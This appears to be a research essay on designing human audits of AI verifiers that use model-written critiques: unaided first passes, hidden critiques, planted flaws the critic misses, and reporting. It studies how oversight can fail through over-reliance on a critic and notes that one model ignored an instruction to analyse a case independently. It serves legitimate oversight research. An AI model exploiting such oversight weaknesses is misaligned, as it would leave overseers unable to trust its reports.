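| Auditors record their findings before they see the critique | An unaided verdict on every item | Longer reviews |
| A random share of items comes without a critique | An error estimate that the critic has not influenced, and a measure of the critic's effect | Fewer flaws found in that share |
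| The critique contains only evidence that auditors can check | The auditor's own judgment of what counts as a flaw | True comments that nobody can demonstrate |
| The critic comes from a different model family than the verifier | Some independence between critic and verifier | Possibly a weaker critic |
| The company plants flaws that the critic misses | A measure of what auditors find beyond the critique | Time to make and review the flaws |
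| Auditors see the critique only if they ask | Unaided work on some items | Auditors may not ask when they need help |

### Recording an unaided pass first

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers an automated review only after they have submitted their own comments, though they did not test this. In the earlier example with 100 flaws, an auditor working this way finds 50 alone, including 20 of the 40 that the critic flagged. If the auditor then accepts 90% of the other 20 flagged flaws, the total rises to 68, compared with 54 when the auditor sees the critique from the start. The critique can't have influenced the auditor's first list, so comparing that list with the critic's still gives the correct estimate of 100 flaws.

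The gain depends on whether people will revise a verdict they have already recorded. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's conclusions from the start, and eight saw them only after recording provisional answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second 65%. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image.

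But the radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, about 5% of those that disagreed with it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. If auditors accepted 5% of the critic's correct comments on flaws they had missed, the total in the example would be 51 instead of 68. They would need to accept more than a fifth to beat ordinary assisted review. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* also reports that doctors tended to stick to their first list of diagnoses, and suggests that asking for answers in two stages may have made this worse.

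Doctors in another trial were more willing to revise their answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered first scored 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who could use it from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%, though they did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This AI explained where it disagreed with the doctor, whereas the veterinary AI gave only flags and confidence scores. That may be why the doctors revised more. Model-written critiques are closer to these explanations than to flags and scores.

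The same trial shows that the person can also influence the model. When the AI received the doctor's answers along with the case, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen any answers. This happened even though the instructions told it to analyse the case independently first. A company should therefore generate the critique without giving the critic the auditor's notes.

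Auditors may also search less carefully if they know a critique is coming. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people covered less of a mammogram on their first look when software marks would follow than when there was no software. If a less careful search lowered the auditor's unaided recall from 50% to 40%, the first pass would find 40 of the 100 flaws and the final total would be about 62. The estimated number of flaws would still be 100, as long as recall fell equally for every kind of flaw.

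Even so, looking before the marks appear can help. In one of that paper's own experiments, 20 untrained volunteers searched mammograms for cancers, with the marks either visible from the start or shown only after a first answer. They missed fewer cancers when they answered first, especially when the marks were wrong, without raising more false alarms.

The company has to save the first list, because the final one is no longer independent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed samples on their own and then saw an AI's assessment. On average, they moved their answers about halfway towards the AI's, whether that made the answers better or worse. Time pressure strengthened the effect.

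The main drawback is the extra time. Doctors who answered first in the trial by Everett and colleagues took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from a European medical society, cites several studies in which radiologists read scans faster when they could see the software's marks from the start, and performed only slightly worse.

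Suppose an unaided code review takes 50 minutes and checking the critique afterwards adds 20. In the time unaided auditors need to find 50 flaws, auditors who also check the critique would review 71% as many items and find about 49 flaws. Assisted auditors would find about 40 if their reviews took a third longer than unaided ones, as they did on average in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Auditors who record an unaided pass first therefore find more flaws per item, but not necessarily more per hour. This design would help a company with a fixed set of items, such as a benchmark, more than one that can always sample more programs.

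### Leaving a random share of items without a critique

Hiding the critique on a random fifth of the items adds no reading time. Those items give an estimate of the verifier's errors that the critic has not influenced, but it can be imprecise. If unaided auditors mark 5% of programs as flawed, the standard error of that figure is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 unaided reviews and about 3.4 points with 40, a fifth of that number. The estimate also leaves out flaws that the auditors miss.

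The company can still run the critic on these items and save its comments without showing them to anyone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment. The company can compare the hidden comments with the auditor's list to estimate how many flaws both missed. Someone can then check the comments, so the company doesn't lose the flaws that only the critic found.

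Random assignment also allows a fair test of the critic's effect, but simply comparing items with and without a critique can mislead. Wang and Baiocchi explain that people adapt to a tool, and that this changes how they work both with it and without it. They define separate effects for getting help for the first time, getting used to it and losing it. Here is an invented example:

| Auditor's past reviews | This review | Flaws found |
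|---|---|---|
| Always unaided | Unaided | 50% |
| Always unaided | With a critique | 60% |
| Always with a critique | With a critique | 54% |
| Always with a critique | Unaided | 40% |

Critiques raise recall by 10 points at first, but it falls by 6 as auditors get used to them, so the lasting gain is 4 points. If the company occasionally hid the critique from auditors who normally have one, it would compare 54% recall with the critique to 40% without it and conclude that the critic adds 14 points. Ten of those points come from auditors getting worse at working alone.

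To avoid this error, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people never get help, some always do, and the rest start or stop getting it at different times. They reviewed 274 earlier randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with adaptation. Their design needs enough auditors to fill all these groups. It also assumes that the tool does not change during the trial and makes a single recommendation, whereas a critique can contain several comments. Wang and Baiocchi still argue that the same concerns apply to language models.

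Unaided reviews may also help auditors keep their skills. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that people who oversee AI should regularly do the underlying task without it, so that they can still judge its output. They base this on research on automation and did not test it on auditors.

### Changing the critique or the critic

A critic could give auditors only evidence they can check. For the "/safedir" function, the critique would state only that the function opened "/safedir_other/notes.txt". The auditor would then decide whether the task forbids that. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues supports this approach, because quotes without the AI's reasoning or verdict did not cause over-reliance.

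But a failing input still directs the auditor to one part of the program, and the auditor may relax if the critic doesn't supply one. This design also leaves out true comments that the critic can't demonstrate, such as a warning that an attacker could swap a file for a link at the right moment. How much this matters depends on the critic. Dong's AI auditor often gave no valid input, whereas the newer reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested nearly always backed a rejection with a reproduction.

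If the verifier is a language model, the company can choose a critic from another model family. The two may then share fewer blind spots, but the reduction is often small, and a weaker critic could cancel out the benefit. The critique would still influence the auditors who read it.

### Planting flaws that the critic misses

Planting flaws can show whether a critique makes auditors overlook problems it doesn't mention, but only if the critic misses some of the planted flaws. If a company planted only flaws that its critic catches, assisted auditors in the example would find 90% of them and unaided auditors 50%, so the company would see a large benefit and no harm.

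As a starting point, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five collections of worked answers and arguments in which experts had checked what was right and wrong. It also reports how often AI models could identify the specific mistake.

| Collection | Contents | Items marked reliable | Flaws the best model identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Model-written answers to medical questions, with the models' own mistakes | 222 | 80% |
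| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct science solutions and flawed ones written by experts | 382 | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and flawed maths solutions written by models | 190 | 87% |
| Python650 | Model-written arguments about whether a program is correct | 1,266 | 77% |
| CELS | Model-written answers on law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), checked sentence by sentence | 372 | 82–87% |

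The hardest test used 294 arguments from Python650 that reached the right verdict on a program but gave the wrong reasons. The best model identified the mistake in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. Some of the misses may reflect disagreement about what the mistake was, since the experts often differed. A critique can go wrong in the same way if it rejects a flawed program but describes a flaw that isn't there.

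The models in these tests, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, are now old, so a company should run its own critic on a collection like this and plant the kinds of flaws that the critic misses. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that many of their flaws are somewhat artificial, so it would also make sense to include old false accepts. Flaws that a critic misses tend to be hard, so auditors will probably catch a smaller share of them than of flaws in general. The important measure is the difference in recall between auditors who saw the critique and auditors who didn't.

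This test takes a lot of time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 50% to 30%, a company would need about 90 readings of seeded flaws in each group. At 50 minutes per reading, the two groups would take about 150 hours in total.

Companies can also continually plant a small number of flaws. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers could give an overseer who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to evaluate performance.

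### Giving help only on request

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared upfront help with help on request at WirelessCar, a company in Gothenburg. Ten employees each reviewed two pull requests. For one, an AI assistant summarised the changes and listed possible problems before the review began, while for the other it only answered the reviewer's questions.

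Participants generally preferred the upfront review, particularly for large or unfamiliar changes. Some preferred to ask for help when they knew the code well or wanted to stay in control. One worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. The same person proposed starting with a summary of the code, looking for problems alone and then asking the AI whether there were any more. The first search for problems would then be unaided, though the summary could still steer it. The researchers used interviews and observation and did not measure how many bugs people found, so we can't conclude from this study which kind of help works better.

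In one experiment from *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, untrained volunteers gave an answer on each mammogram and could then ask to see the software's marks. They asked on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%.

The volunteers did not ask for help significantly more often when there was a cancer than when there wasn't. People who have overlooked something often have no reason to think they need help. Letting auditors choose when to see the critique also makes it harder to estimate errors from the results. If they ask for it mainly on difficult programs, the programs they review unaided will be easier than average.

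### When unaided reviewers find almost nothing

The strongest objection to leaving some checking unaided is that people may find very few of the errors in advanced work. On the medical answers in FindTheFlaws, a single clinician identified the mistake 34% of the time, compared with 80% for the best model. A team of clinicians might have done better, but models have also improved since then.

An independent check can find too few flaws to be useful. Suppose there are 100 flaws, the critic flags 40 of them, and unaided auditors find five, including two that the critic flagged. The capture-recapture formula gives the correct total, 40 × 5 / 2 = 100. But if the lists happened to share one flaw instead of two, the estimate would be 200, and if they shared three, it would be about 67.

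In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided fact-checkers were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences where it was least confident. An auditor who finds few flaws can still be valuable if the critic and verifier miss those flaws.

Seeded flaws can show whether this is still true. If unaided auditors review 60 seeded flaws and find none, their recall on flaws like those is probably below 5%. Their unaided review would then provide almost no separate check, and the company would have to get one elsewhere.

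An audit could run the code on new inputs, ask for a formal proof that a computer can check, or use a different model. Running the code reveals only flaws that the tested inputs trigger, and a different model may share the critic's blind spots. A proof guarantees only the property that someone wrote down. For instance, someone could correctly prove that the "/safedir" function opens only paths whose text begins with "/safedir", and both security flaws would remain. People may still be able to judge whether the property is the right one to prove, even if they could not check the proof themselves.

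### What an audit report should state

Readers of an audit can't tell how independent it was unless the report explains how the auditors used the critic. Mitchell and colleagues point out that recording a person's view before they see the AI's leaves a trail for later analysis. Researchers also use this method to measure reliance on AI, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026).

For the example in which the auditor works alone first, a report could contain the following:

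| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| How the company chose the items | At random from the programs the verifier accepted |
| Which critic it used | The model and version, and whether the verifier uses a related model |
| What the critic saw | The task and the program, but not the auditors' notes |
| Who saw the critique, and when | Every auditor, after submitting their own findings |
| What auditors found before seeing it | 50 flaws, including 20 of the 40 the critic flagged |
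| What changed afterwards | Auditors added 18 flaws, withdrew none and rejected two of the critic's flags |
| How auditors did on seeded flaws | Recall before and after the critique, with separate figures for flaws the critic misses |

Readers need the figures from before the critique to estimate the total number of flaws. The final list of 68, which includes 38 of the critic's flags, would give an estimate of 40 × 68 / 38, or about 72, instead of 100.
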